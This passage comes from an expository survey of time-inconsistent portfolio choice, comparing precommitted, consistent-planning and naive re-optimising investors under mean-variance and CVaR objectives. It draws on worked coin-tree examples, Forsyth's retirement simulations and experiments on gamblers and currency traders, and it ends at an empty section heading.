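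Dang and Chen (2025), in *Multi-period Mean-Buffered Probability of Exceedance in Defined Contribution Portfolio Optimization*, apply this to people saving for retirement, with an objective that adds a multiple of CVaR to the mean. They prove that a finite best threshold exists, which earlier work had assumed, though there may be more than one. With the threshold fixed, the saver's utility is a line with a kink at the threshold. If the saver looks at the worst 5% of outcomes and gives CVaR the same weight as the mean, a dollar below the threshold counts 1 + 1/0.05 = 21 times as much as a dollar above it.

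They also study the inverse of CVaR. The saver chooses a disaster level, say $100,000, and the measure gives the size of the worst fraction of outcomes whose average is $100,000. Dang and Chen prove that with suitable weights this measure and CVaR lead to the same committed plans. A saver can therefore specify either a probability or a sum of money and be bound to the same threshold and trades.

Cong and Oosterlee argue that a committed investor stays consistent with an investment target but not with an attitude to risk. The investor's original aversion to variance helped set the target, and from then on only the target matters.

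The target also depends on when the agent set it. Suppose two investors in the market described above differ only in when they planned. Both have $100,000, γ = 0.024 and five years until retirement. One is bound to a plan made five years ago, with a target of about $200,000 and $101,000 in the stock. The other plans today, and the same formula gives a target of about $167,000 and $64,000 in the stock. Likewise, an agent in the coin tree that first planned after tails would have a target of 4.5 and a utility of 1.8x − 0.2x², and would gamble.

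A critic can fairly call this arbitrary, since the two investors face the same future. The precommitter replies that their pasts differ, because the first investor's holding belongs to a plan that covered all the ways the first five years might have gone. By the standard used to choose it, that plan does better as a whole because it includes more stock in this case. The two sides disagree about whether that is a reason to hold the stock now that the other possibilities are gone.

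### Wealth above the target

The committed plan can also become irrational by anyone's standard. Cui, Li, Wang and Zhu raised this objection in 2012 for investors who trade at fixed dates, and Cui and colleagues extended it to continuous trading in a market where prices can jump.

The plan goes wrong when the investor's wealth exceeds the sum that would grow to the target in the bank. The bracket in the policy then turns negative and the investor sells the stock short, borrowing shares to sell them and profiting only if the price falls. Since the stock has a higher expected return than the bank, this lowers the investor's expected wealth compared with keeping the money in the bank. *Time Consistent Behavioral Portfolio Policy for Dynamic Mean-Variance Formulation* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2014) describes the problem using the trade-off between mean and variance that would justify the plan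 at each moment. This trade-off falls linearly as wealth rises and is negative above the threshold, as if the investor disliked a high mean.

If the investor trades continuously and the stock price doesn't jump, wealth approaches the threshold without crossing it, because the bet shrinks in proportion to the distance left. With a multiple of 1.25, a jump would have to raise the stock price by more than 80% to push wealth past the threshold. An investor who trades once a year could overshoot without a jump, because the price can move a long way between trades.

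Suppose the investor has $100,000 and five years left, and has followed the plan by borrowing a little to hold $101,000 of stock. The stock then doubles overnight. Wealth is now about $201,000, and $181,000 would be enough to reach the target. Under the committed plan, the investor must now short $25,000 of stock. Expected final wealth is then $216,000, less than the $222,000 the investor could get without risk by keeping all the money in the bank.

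The remedy is to take money out. The plan's expected result is $6,000 below what the bank would pay, while a sensible use of the stock with the same variance would have an expected result $6,000 above it. The investor can therefore withdraw about $10,900, which would have grown to $12,000, and invest the rest sensibly to reach the same mean of $216,000 with the same variance. Cui and colleagues prove that, in general, a policy revised in this way gives the same mean and variance of final wealth as the committed one and may also free up cash along the way.

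However, the cash is free only if the investor leaves it out of the variance. If the investor banks the $10,900 and counts it as part of final wealth, the revised policy is another way of investing the same money, so it cannot score higher than the committed policy, which was already the best. Counting the cash raises the mean on a branch that is already far above the others, which the original objective penalises. The fault is therefore in the variance objective, which can rank more money below less. The same fault leads an agent to take $1 instead of $20 after tails. Commitment exposes it by making the investor follow the policy that the objective ranks highest.

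Other authors defend the fixed target as a sensible goal in itself. Dang and Chen report that most investors have in mind a minimum sum they want to end up with, and would rather not redefine it each time their wealth changes. They quote an earlier paper on CVaR, according to which fixing the shortfall target for all later dates "makes intuitive sense". They argue that the saver has no incentive to leave the committed plan, because it is time-consistent for the goal of avoiding a shortfall below that sum.

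This defence is stronger for CVaR than for variance. A saver with a kinked utility function never prefers less money to more, whereas under squared distance, ending $10,000 above the target is as bad as ending $10,000 below it. The defence also changes the agent's assumed goal. A saver whose real goal is to avoid falling short of a fixed sum has an ordinary expected-utility objective and was never time-inconsistent, so they don't need to bind their future self. Binding matters for an agent that will still want to apply the original formula from scratch next year.

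### Binding devices and their limits

Strotz described two ways to bind such an agent. It can fix its future actions irrevocably, or arrange what he called "a penalty for his future self if he should misbehave". In the coin tree, a fine of more than 20 cents for gambling is enough, because it lowers the gamble's score after tails below the dollar's score of 1. The agent then never gambles and never pays the fine, so a credible threat can cost less than removing the option. The CVaR agent needs a fine of more than 50 cents.

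Investors have several devices of this kind. They can put money in an account with a penalty for early withdrawal, adopt a written rule for how much stock to hold, or hand the money to a manager under a mandate that limits what the manager may do. They can also place a stop-loss order, an instruction to a broker to sell if the price falls to a set level.

A commitment device has to fit the plan. A stop-loss order forces the investor to sell after a fall, when the committed mean-variance plan calls for buying. Such an order would suit the casino gambler Chen and Zhou mention, who plans to stop when losing and play on when winning, but then does the opposite. A rule that keeps 60% of the money in stock doesn't implement the mean-variance plan either, because the planned share changes with wealth. In the example above, the share goes from 80% at the start to 26% if wealth reaches $150,000 after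 five years, or to 158% if wealth falls to $80,000.

If the investor delegates to a manager with instructions to maximise the mean minus a penalty on variance, and the manager works this out anew every year, the manager will abandon the first plan just as the investor would have. The mandate should instead state the target and ask the manager to minimise the expected squared distance from it. This objective stays consistent over time, although the investor may find it hard to accept a mandate that calls for more stock after every bad year.

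Binding can also backfire when the agent learns something unexpected. Suppose the agent has had the second toss removed, and learns after tails that the second coin would have won three times in four. Had it known this at the start, the plan to gamble would have scored 0.75, well above 0.45. An agent bound instead to the utility function 1.2x − 0.2x² would take the improved gamble, because its expected utility is 0.75 × 1.6 = 1.2, against 1.0 for the dollar. Binding the agent to a goal rather than an action lets it respond to news. But the target was still based on the old probabilities, and an agent that had known the true ones would have set it at 4 instead of 3.

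The most serious limit on commitment is that the later self has a motive to escape it. An investor can cancel a stop-loss order, dismiss a manager or rewrite a rule, and will most want to do so when the plan matters most. An outside party doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose the agent pays a dealer four cents before the first toss to remove the second. After tails, the agent would pay up to 20 cents to restore the second toss, and a dealer who can restore it cheaply will agree. An agent that foresees this second bargain won't pay for the first. It needs a dealer who is also bound to the plan, or a way to keep to the plan without a dealer, such as resolve or the ability to change its own objective.

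## Plan around what the future self will do

An agent that cannot bind its later self to a plan can use what Strotz called consistent planning. He described such an agent as learning to "select the present action which will be best in the light of future disobedience" (quoted in Hu, Huang and Li, 2018, *Equilibrium for Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Control under Constraint*).

### A game between selves

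Suppose that before the first toss in the coin tree, someone offers the agent 42 cents for sure to stay out of it. The agent still maximises E[X] − 0.2·Var[X]. Its favourite plan is to turn down the offer and take the dollar after tails, which scores 0.45. But a consistent planner reasons backward from the last choice. After tails, it will score the gamble at 1.2 and the dollar at 1, so it will gamble. Entering the tree therefore means gambling, which scores only 0.40 from the start. The sure 42 cents scores 0.42, so the agent takes it.

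A naive agent turns the offer down because it expects a score of 0.45. After tails it gambles, so the policy it carries out is worth 0.40 by the standard it used at the start. A planner that foresees the gamble avoids this mistake but still can't carry out the plan it prefers, so it would pay up to 3 cents for a way to commit. If commitment costs 2 cents, an agent that pays, enters and takes the dollar after tails scores 0.43, which is better than either agent does without commitment.

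According to *Variance strikes back* (2025), Pollak and then Peleg and Yaari developed Strotz's idea into a game in which the agent's selves at different times are the players. A policy is an equilibrium if no self wants to change its action, given what later selves will do. With a finite number of dates, the agent can find an equilibrium by working backwards. The last self picks its best action in every situation it might face, then the previous self picks its best action given those choices, and so on back to the first self.

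This resembles Bellman's method, but Bellman's method keeps only one number at each fork, the value of continuing. A consistent planner needs the mean and variance of the payoff from its later self's choices, because the earlier self will apply its own formula to them. After tails, the gamble has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4. If the planner kept only the score of 1.2 and treated it as a sure payment, it would value the tree at 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.528 and turn down the 42 cents. It would then be using a different objective, a nested risk measure.

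### Selves that last an instant

An investor who can trade at any moment has a new self at every moment, which causes a problem for the definition. A self that controls the holding for a single instant has no effect on wealth, so no self could ever gain by changing its action and every policy would count as an equilibrium. He and Zhou trace the solution to work that Ekeland and Lazrak published from 2006 onwards. Each self controls a short interval of length ε and expects its successors to follow the policy. Write J(t, x; û) for the score of policy û at time t and wealth x. The policy is an equilibrium if, at every time and wealth and for every alternative a,

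limit as ε → 0 of [J(t, x; a for a time ε, then û) − J(t, x; û)] / ε ≤ 0

In words, the rate at which a self gains from a brief deviation is never positive.

Liang, Luo and Zhang (2026), in *Equilibrium for regular-singular control under mean-variance criterion*, credit Basak and Chabakauri (2010) with the first systematic derivation of such policies for mean-variance investors who trade continuously. Björk and Murgoci then derived equations for a much wider class of problems. The starting point is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation, the continuous-time form of Bellman's principle. If V is the value of the agent's position and money arrives only at the end, the equation requires that V stay level on average under the best action and never rise on average under any other.

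The extended HJB equations add terms to this. He and Zhou explain that some of the terms appear when the objective refers to the current date or wealth, and another when it is not linear in an expected value. All of them vanish for a time-consistent objective. Mean-variance with a constant γ needs only the last of these terms, along with a second unknown function g(t, x), the expected final wealth under the equilibrium policy. For an investor with u dollars in one stock, the equation becomes

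max over u of { expected rate of change of V − (γ/2)·(g′·σ·u)² } = 0

where g′ is the amount that one more dollar now adds to expected final wealth. The product g′·σ·u measures how far the next instant's news will move expected final wealth. The subtracted term is therefore the penalty on the spread between branches, the same one that separated the scores before and after the coin toss, applied here to one instant at a time.

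In the market with one stock and a bank, this equation has a simple solution. A dollar today grows to e^(r(T−t)) in the bank, and that is g′. Holding u dollars of stock raises expected final wealth at the rate (μ − r)·u·e^(r(T−t)), and the penalty is (γ/2)·σ²·u²·e^(2r(T−t)). The difference between the two is greatest when

u = (μ − r)/(γσ²) · e^(−r(T−t))

### A holding that ignores wealth

The previous section's investor has $100,000, ten years to go and γ = 0.024. As a consistent planner, this investor puts about $43,000 in the stock at the start, $47,000 after five years and $52,000 at the end. The committed investor puts $80,000 in the stock at the start, and can take the extra risk because its later trades will bring the outcomes of the different branches closer together. The consistent planner starts with less because it knows its later selves won't make those trades.

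At the start, the investor values the planner's policy as much as a sure $135,000 at retirement. Keeping all the money in the bank is worth $122,000 and the committed policy is worth $140,000, so this investor loses about $5,000 by being unable to commit.

Wealth does not appear in the formula. After five years the planner holds $47,000 of stock whether it has $80,000 or $150,000, as would someone with $20 million and the same γ. A sure sum added to final wealth raises the mean but does not change the variance, so it does not affect how much risk to take. An investor with CARA utility and α = γ would hold the same amount.

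Few people invest like this. He and Jiang, in *Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection with Dynamic Targets for Expected Terminal Wealth*, call the policy unappealing. Replacing variance with monotone mean-variance doesn't help. Wang, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Time-consistent portfolio selection with monotone mean-variance preferences*, find that the planner then holds more stock, but the amount still doesn't depend on wealth. But if the interest rate varies at random, the equilibrium holding depends on wealth even when γ is constant, according to *Mean-variance portfolio selection and variance hedging with random coefficients* (2018).

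One repair is to let risk aversion fall as wealth rises. Björk, Murgoci and Zhou (2014) divided γ by current wealth, so the share of wealth the planner invests in the risky asset changes only with time. *Dynamic Mean-Variance Asset Allocation in General Incomplete Markets* (2024) does the same. Others have made 1/γ a linear or piecewise-linear function of wealth. He and Jiang object that nobody knows which of these describes real investors, because people cannot easily say what their γ is, though they can say how much money they hope to end up with.

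He and Jiang therefore give the investor a target instead of a penalty. At each moment, the investor minimises the variance of final wealth, subject to an expected final wealth at least as high as the current target. The policy depends on how the target moves with wealth:

| Target for expected final wealth | Equilibrium holding of stock |
|---|---|
| Current wealth times a chosen rate of return | A share of wealth that is the same at every wealth level |
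| What the bank would pay on current wealth, plus a premium | A dollar amount that is the same at every wealth level |
| A weighted average of what the bank would pay and a fixed aspiration | A dollar amount proportional to the gap between current wealth and the discounted aspiration |

With the last target, the investor buys more stock after losses, as the committed investor does, and no later self wants to change the plan. This aspiration is a fixed sum that every self shares, so it partly replaces a binding device.

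A penalty on variance and a target for the mean are interchangeable for a committed investor, since each γ has a target that leads to the same plan, but they are not interchangeable for a consistent planner. Suppose the investor in the ten-year example always aims for the expected wealth that a new committed plan with γ = 0.024 would give. In equilibrium, it then holds $80,000 of stock at the start instead of $43,000. When reducing variance gets harder, a self with a penalty can accept a lower mean, but a self with a target has to reach the target however much variance that takes. He and Jiang prove that, in general, the investor holds more stock with a target than with a penalty.

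### Several equilibria, or none

In a finite tree, ties are the only source of multiple equilibria. If the coin-tree agent multiplies variance by exactly 0.25, the dollar and the gamble both score 1 after tails. Entering the tree is worth 0.4375 if the later self takes the dollar and 0.25 if it gambles. If the agent is offered 42 cents to stay out, it can reasonably enter or stay out, depending on what it expects its later self to choose, though that later self is indifferent between the two. Liang and colleagues encounter such ties in a model of an insurer buying reinsurance, and assume that the insurer always picks the largest of the equally good interventions.

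In continuous time, there can be many equilibria even without ties. In *Equilibrium Investment with Random Risk Aversion*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) study an investor that is unsure of its own risk aversion. It maximises a weighted average of the certainty equivalents for each possible degree of risk aversion. Cheng and colleagues look for equilibria in which the share of wealth in stock depends only on time. They find at most one if the investor's expected risk aversion is finite. If it is infinite, because very high values are not rare enough, holding no stock is always an equilibrium, and there may be infinitely many others.

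There are multiple equilibria because each self's best choice depends on how much risk it expects later selves to take. If they will hold no stock, final wealth is safe, and the highest possible degrees of risk aversion make even a little risk not worth taking. If they will hold stock, the certainty equivalents for those high degrees are already close to zero. A little more risk can hardly lower them, so the present self buys stock as well. Cheng and colleagues propose choosing the equilibrium that scores highest at the start. They prove that such an equilibrium, if it exists, is also the best one at every later date, so no later self would prefer to switch. An infinite expected risk aversion is an unusual assumption, but the example shows that the rule "do what is best given your later selves" can fail to settle what to do.

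Sometimes no equilibrium exists. He and Zhou cite a problem of choosing when to stop with non-exponential discounting that has none. In markets where trading cannot remove every risk, the equations can also be too hard to solve, and *Equilibrium Portfolio Selection under Utility-Variance Analysis of Log Returns in Incomplete Markets* (2025) gives only an approximate equilibrium for the general case.

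### What each self takes as given

The definition used so far is called closed-loop. Later selves set their holdings by a rule based on current wealth, so an earlier self's gains or losses change what they hold. Under the alternative, open-loop definition, each self assumes that later holdings depend only on the path the market takes, not on changes in its own wealth.

*Equilibrium strategies for stochastic control problems with higher-order moments* (2025) notes that the two definitions give the same policy for mean-variance with constant γ and a market whose parameters don't change randomly. Later holdings don't depend on wealth in this case, so it makes no difference whether a self can influence them through wealth. He and Zhou report that when γ is divided by wealth, the open-loop policy differs from the closed-loop one if the investor chooses a number of dollars to hold, but matches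 it if the investor chooses a percentage of wealth.

A simple spending problem shows a worse defect in the open-loop definition. Suppose someone has $100 to spend over four days. Each day's self takes the spending on the other three days as fixed, so it can only spend what is left over. Every way of dividing the $100 is then an equilibrium, including spending it all on the last day. Under the closed-loop definition, a self that spends more leaves less for its successors, so it has a real choice about how much to spend. He and Zhou prefer closed-loop policies for these reasons, though Hu and colleagues think it is still unclear which definition is best. *Mixed Equilibrium Solution of Time-Inconsistent Stochastic LQ Problem* (Ni, Li and colleagues, 2018) constructs a case in which neither kind of equilibrium exists for some starting points, but ten mixtures of the two do.

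Researchers also disagree about how strict the test over a shrinking interval should be. A policy passes the test even if a self can gain ε² by deviating from it for a time ε, because ε²/ε goes to zero. *Strong and Weak Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time* (2018) calls policies that pass only this test weak equilibria. Under a strong equilibrium, no sufficiently short deviation yields any gain. He and Zhou report a proof that Basak and Chabakauri's problem has no strong equilibrium.

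The formula for the holding shows why. A self that controls a short interval can commit to a plan within it, buying a little more stock after a loss and a little less after a gain. In the ten-year example, this raises the score by about $42 if the interval is a year, but by only 28 cents if it is a month. An investor who can commit for at most a month would therefore gain almost nothing by leaving the equilibrium, so the lack of a strong equilibrium matters little in practice.

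### When every self prefers another plan

An equilibrium can be worse than another feasible plan according to every self. For example, the agent that averages the worst 80% of outcomes could face the coin tree with different payoffs. Before the first toss, it can take $1 and stay out. If it plays, heads pays $1.10, and tails gives it a choice between $1.20 for sure and a fair toss for $4 or nothing.

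After tails, the toss is worth 1.50 to this agent, so it will gamble rather than take the $1.20. From the start, entering the tree and gambling is worth only 0.94, so the consistent planner takes the $1. Entering and then taking the $1.20 would be worth 1.14 at the start, 1.10 after heads and 1.20 after tails. Every self would prefer that plan to the $1, and it pays at least $1.10 whatever happens. But the planner can't carry it out, because its later self would gamble after tails.

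Foresight can even leave an agent worse off. He and Zhou cite O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), who studied when present-biased people choose to collect an immediate reward. Someone who foresees giving in later sees less point in waiting, so they may collect too early. A naive person, who wrongly expects to hold out, may wait longer and do better in the long run.

### Thirty years of retirement saving

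In *Multiperiod Mean Conditional Value at Risk Asset Allocation*, Forsyth (2020) measured how much a saver can lose by planning consistently. The saver is 35, earns $100,000 a year after inflation, and puts $20,000 a year into a pension account for 30 years, or $600,000 in all. Once a year, the saver divides the account between a US stock index and Treasury bills, without borrowing or selling short. Forsyth fitted his market model, which allows for sudden crashes, to inflation-adjusted returns from 1926 to 2017.

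The saver's objective is the average of the worst 5% of outcomes (the 5% CVaR) plus a multiple of the mean. Forsyth calculated the committed plan and the consistent plan for this objective and compared both with a simple rule that always keeps 40% in stock. He chose the multiples so that all three strategies had about the same median, then ran each through 2.56 million simulated markets. The results, in thousands of dollars, were:

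| Strategy | Median | Mean | Average of worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed plan | 1,067 | 2,433 | 683 |
| Constant 40% in stock | 1,084 | 1,162 | 598 |
| Consistent planning | 1,079 | 1,341 | 530 |

The committed plan had to beat the consistent one on the objective as measured at the start, because that is what it maximises. Surprisingly, the consistent planner also did worse in the tail than the 40% rule, although only the planner was meant to protect the tail. In the worst 5% of its outcomes, the consistent planner ended up with an average of $70,000 less than it had paid in.

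Forsyth's explanation is that the consistent plan responds little to wealth. Doubling every result doubles both the mean and the CVaR, so a self with twice the money and no further contributions faces the same problem at twice the scale. Forsyth proves that when the saver makes only a single initial investment, the equilibrium share of stock depends only on the date. With yearly contributions, the share depends only weakly on wealth once the account is large. Each self measures its worst cases from its current wealth, so a saver who has fallen behind invests much like one who is far ahead.

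The committed saver instead has a fixed threshold of about $807,000 and adjusts depending on whether they are on track to reach it. Above the threshold only the mean counts, which encourages a saver who is far ahead to hold more stock and helps explain the high mean. Forsyth finds the fixed threshold more natural. Someone with a billion dollars might worry about ending up with less than 50 million, while someone with a million might worry about ending up with less than 500,000, a much larger share of their wealth.

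The numbers look accurate enough for this comparison. Forsyth's calculation for the consistent planner was less precise than the others, with errors of perhaps 9%, but he estimates that an exact solution would raise the planner's CVaR to 540 at most. It is less clear how much the result counts against consistent planning, because the planner gave much more weight to the mean. To equalise the medians, Forsyth multiplied the mean by 2.5 for the consistent planner and by only 0.1 for the committed saver. On the planner's own objective, CVaR plus 2.5 times the mean, the consistent plan scores about 3,880 and the 40% rule about 3,500, so the plan beats the rule on that objective despite doing worse in the tail. The committed plan scores about 6,770 on the same objective, even though Forsyth designed it for a different one.

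Forsyth concludes that there is little to gain from enforcing time consistency, since a saver can adopt the fixed threshold as a goal instead. A saver who will reapply the original formula every year cannot follow the committed plan, and would also need some resolve to keep to the 40% rule. That saver's alternative to planning around later selves is to re-optimise each year without foreseeing them, which Forsyth did not simulate.

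## Re-optimise at every step, as people often do

An agent that re-optimises finds the best plan from its current state, takes the first step, and then repeats the process. Strotz's naive agent does this, but the rule also has defenders.

### The case for looking only ahead

The two investors from earlier each have $100,000, five years left and the same γ. The one bound to an old plan holds $101,000 of stock, and the one who plans today holds $64,000. A re-optimiser would hold $64,000 in either investor's position. The past is fixed, and outcomes that didn't occur can no longer help or hurt the investor, so it is hard to see why they should affect what the investor buys now.

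A second argument is that the re-optimiser keeps its original objective. Vigna (2020), in *On time consistency for mean-variance portfolio selection*, points out that the committed investor acts like someone aiming at a fixed target, and the consistent planner like someone with exponential utility. Both behave as if they had replaced the mean-variance objective, whereas the re-optimiser applies it at every date.

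Pedersen and Peskir turned this idea into a policy in 2017 and called it dynamically optimal. As Vigna describes it, the policy uses the formula for the committed plan but replaces the starting date and starting wealth with the current ones. She compares it to the rolling-horizon methods that engineers use, in which a controller computes a whole plan, carries out the first part and then computes a new plan. In earlier work on pensions, she and Menoncin found that a re-optimising saver reacts better than a committed one to extreme market returns, good or bad, because the target keeps adjusting.

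Chen and Zhou reject the label "dynamically optimal". When an investor trades continuously, each self picks a plan that is optimal at that moment but carries out only its first instant. Over ten years, the investor follows the first instants of countless different plans, and Chen and Zhou argue that the result is not optimal in any sense. The coin tree has too few choices to show this problem, since after tails the last self gets the gamble it wants.

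The argument from the fixed past does not answer this objection, because it gives a reason to ignore what has already happened but no reason to ignore what one's later selves will do. The consistent planner also looks only ahead, and its holding does not depend on the past either. So the argument counts against commitment but does not favour the naive agent over the planner. Loyalty to the objective is a better defence, but its value depends on what the resulting policy achieves.

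### The limit of short commitments

With a finite number of dates, the naive policy is easy to find. The agent follows its best plan until the next date, then solves the problem again, and the naive policy is the sequence of pieces it actually follows. In continuous time, each piece lasts a single instant and has no effect on wealth, so the policy can't be constructed this way.

Chen and Zhou avoid this problem with an investor who commits for short periods. She divides the time to the final date into 2ⁿ equal periods and, at the start of each, makes a new optimal plan that she follows until the period ends. If n is 0, she is an ordinary precommitter. If she has ten years, she replans once, after five years, when n is 1, and about every three and a half days when n is 10. Chen and Zhou show that as n grows, her wealth approaches a limiting process, and they define the naive policy as the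 one that generates it. Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random movement, is similarly the limit of a random walk with ever smaller steps.

For a constant γ, the policy follows from the committed investor's formula, under which the stock holding is a fixed multiple of the distance to a target. An investor who starts a new plan at time t with wealth x sets the target at

g = x·e^(r(T−t)) + (1/γ)·e^(θ²(T−t)), with θ = (μ − r)/σ

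where θ is the stock's excess return per unit of volatility. Putting this target into the committed investor's formula makes wealth cancel out and leaves a holding of

(μ − r)/(γσ²) · e^(−r(T−t)) · e^(θ²(T−t))

The factors before the last one give the consistent planner's holding, so the naive investor holds e^(θ²(T−t)) times as much. With θ = 0.4, that is about five times as much (e^1.6) with ten years left and 2.2 times as much with five years left. At the final date the two holdings are equal.

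The naive investor holds more stock because at each moment it chooses the amount a committed investor would choose at the start of a plan. That amount suits an investor who will buy more after losses and sell after gains, which brings the branches closer together, but the naive investor never makes those trades, although it always intends to.

In the running example, with $100,000, ten years, γ = 0.024 and θ = 0.25, the formulas give the results below, in thousands of dollars. The score is the mean-variance objective evaluated at the start.

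| Policy | Stock at the start | Mean final wealth | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 80 | 158 | 39 | 140 |
| Consistent planning | 43 | 148 | 33 | 135 |
| Naive | 80 | 158 | 46 | 132 |
| All in the bank | 0 | 122 | 0 | 122 |

The naive investor gets the same mean as the committed one but with a wider spread, so its policy is inefficient. It would have done better by its original objective if it had planned for the choices it would later want to make.

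The damage grows with the time horizon and with the quality of the stock. Vigna's formulas imply that once θ²T exceeds ln 3, about 1.1, the naive policy scores lower by the investor's initial objective than leaving everything in the bank. The threshold horizon is nearly 18 years for θ = 0.25 and just under seven for θ = 0.4.

Chen and Zhou prove their results for investors whose goals scale with their wealth. One investor's γ is divided by current wealth, and the other minimises variance while aiming for a set rate of growth. In both cases, the naive policy is inefficient from every date and level of wealth, and it always puts a larger share in stock than the equilibrium policies of Björk, Murgoci and Zhou and of He and Jiang.

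For example, suppose an investor in the same market always aims for expected growth of 5% a year from its current wealth. He and Jiang's planner keeps 60% in stock throughout, while the naive investor starts with 94% and comes down to 60% only at the end. The naive investor aimed to turn $100,000 into an expected $165,000 over ten years, but its actual choices give an expected $179,000 with a standard deviation of $92,000. A committed plan could have reached the same mean with a standard deviation of only $61,000.

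### A ranking that switches with the date

These comparisons use the first self's standard, but a defender of re-optimising may say that standard is the wrong one. Vigna therefore compares the policies at every date. For each future date, she takes the score the investor will give its own position and policy on that date, and averages it over everything that might have happened by then.

On this measure, the consistent planner is ahead of the naive investor at first, then falls behind. The ranking switches after 1.99 years with θ = 0.4 and a ten-year horizon, and after about eleven months in the running example. The date doesn't depend on wealth or γ, but it comes later with a longer horizon or a better stock. In the most extreme case Vigna tabulates, with θ = 0.5 and a 40-year horizon, the planner stays ahead for 17 years. The committed investor is never behind either of them, though the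 naive investor catches up with it on the last day.

The switch happens because, by the law of total variance, averaging the later scores leaves out the spread between the branches the investor may have reached by then. The later the date, the more of the total risk the measure leaves out. On the last day nothing is uncertain, so each investor's score is just its wealth, and the naive investor beats the planner because it took more risk and is richer on average. Later selves may well be glad of the extra money, but this is weak evidence that the risk was worth taking. Vigna concludes that no approach is right for everyone, because the answer depends on how much an investor cares about each date.

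### The gambler who does the opposite

Mathematicians study naive investors because people often seem to behave like them. Barberis (2012) gave a well-known model of this behaviour, in which a casino gambler can make a series of fair bets and leave at any time. The gambler judges results by cumulative prospect theory, which means that he measures gains and losses from where he started, cares less about each further dollar of gain or loss than the one before, and gives small probabilities too much weight.

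A version with two bets of $10 shows how the model works. Suppose that winning $10 is worth 1 to the gambler and winning $20 is worth 1.8, and that losses count 1.2 times as much as equal gains. He treats a probability of 1/4 as if it were 0.3 and a probability of 1/2 as if it were 0.4. Before the first bet, he values his possible plans as follows:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 |
| Bet once | −0.08 |
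| Bet twice whatever happens | −0.11 |
| Bet again after a win, stop after a loss | +0.06 |
| Bet again after a loss, stop after a win | −0.25 |

He would refuse a single bet, but he enters the casino planning to stop if he loses. That plan gives him a one-in-four chance of winning $20 and limits his loss to $10, and he gives extra weight to the small chance of the large prize.

After a win, he can keep his $10, worth 1, or bet again for an even chance of $20 or nothing. The chance of $20 is no longer small, so the bet is worth only 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72, and he stops. After a loss, stopping is worth −1.2. Betting again, with equal chances of breaking even or losing $20 in total, is worth −0.4 × 2.16 = −0.86, so he bets again. He ends up following the last plan in the table, which he had ranked below all the others.

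A gambler who foresaw this would stay out, unless he could commit to leaving after a loss. According to Chen and Zhou, later work on a similar model proves that a naive gambler never stops earlier than one who plans consistently. Ebert and Strack (2015) predict that a naive gambler with an unlimited number of bets goes on until he is bankrupt.

### Sorting people by how they choose

Experiments on whether people abandon their plans often start from the common ratio effect, another of Allais's violations of independence. Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with both chances of winning divided by four. In a two-stage version, the player has a 25% chance of getting through the first stage, and then chooses between the sure $3,000 and the 80% chance of $4,000. Someone with these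 preferences may plan at the start to gamble, but take the sure money after getting through.

People could also avoid the reversal in several ways, for example by sticking to the plan or by ignoring the stages they have already passed. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, separated the possibilities by testing four principles with real money:

- Separability requires that a choice not depend on past events or on branches the player can no longer reach.
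- Timing independence requires the same choice before a chance event as after it.
- Frame independence requires that a different presentation of the same tree not matter.
- Reduction of compound lotteries requires that people treat a gamble in stages like the single gamble with the same final probabilities.

Only timing independence failed. This is the principle that a re-optimiser violates, because its choice after the event differs from the plan it made before. But the result doesn't show that the subjects were naive. A consistent planner who can't commit makes the same last choice as a naive agent, and the only difference is that the planner predicted it.

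To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs to know what people expected. Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, recorded both the decisions people made in trees and the values they put on those trees. In the coin tree, a naive mean-variance agent values the tree at 0.45, the score of the plan it expects to follow, but then gambles. A sophisticated agent, which foresees its own choices, values the tree at 0.40 and also gambles. A resolute agent values it at 0.45 and takes the dollar, because it carries out its plan without an outside commitment device. Hey and Lotito found that most of their subjects were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and that very few were sophisticated.

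If this holds outside the laboratory, few people use consistent planning, even though much of the recent mathematics is about it. The number of resolute subjects also suggests that many people can keep to a plan without being bound to it, though this does not settle whether doing so is rational.

### Planned and actual losses

Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, tested the casino model's predictions on plans and behaviour directly. In their main experiment, 295 people recruited online could bet 50 cents at even odds of doubling it or losing it. Heimer and colleagues divided them at random into three groups:

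- 97 people could make only one bet.
- 99 people could make up to 26 bets in a row and stop at any time.
- 99 people could make the same 26 bets, but first had to set the gain and the loss at which they would stop. These limits were binding.

In the group with binding limits, 94 of the 99 took the first bet. Of these, 84% set a loss limit smaller than their gain limit, and 7% did the reverse. On average they planned to stop after losing $4.20 or winning $7.99.

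The people who could choose freely did the opposite. They were over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first bet than after winning it. Because the first result was luck, a difference in character between winners and losers can't explain this. The plans would have led to a loss 49% of the time and a gain 40% of the time, with some large gains. Actual behaviour led to a loss 36% of the time and a gain 48%, but the losses could be large.

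The comparison is between groups, so it doesn't show any one person breaking a plan. Heimer and colleagues chose this design because it needs fewer assumptions than comparing each person's plan with their own behaviour, and because it let them attach real money to both plans and choices. They also checked that the difference didn't come from who chose to start. Plans and behaviour still differed even when they assumed that everyone in the free group who refused the first bet would have planned to stop after losses.

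Their data from a large online brokerage show what each trader planned and what the same trader then did. The broker required customers to set a gain limit and a loss limit whenever they opened a position, but let them change the limits or close the position at any time. The data run from June 2013 to August 2015 and cover about 15.6 million positions, mostly bets on currencies with borrowed money, held by 187,521 traders in more than 150 countries.

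Of the traders, 46% usually opened positions with the loss limit closer than the gain limit, 32% usually did the reverse, and 22% usually kept the default of equal distances. Traders most often responded to a losing position by moving the loss limit further away, and to a winning one by selling before it reached the gain limit. For the median position, after allowing for borrowing, the gain limit began 3.9 percentage points further away than the loss limit. By the time traders closed their positions, the loss limit was 5.5 points further away than the gain limit.

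The traders faced real stakes, but the causes of their behaviour are harder to identify than in the experiment. Traders knew from the start that they could move their limits, so some may not have meant them as firm plans. Some may also have learned something new about a currency, although the median position lasted only 3.6 hours. The experiment avoids both problems because its limits were binding and everyone knew the odds.

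### Do people want to be bound?

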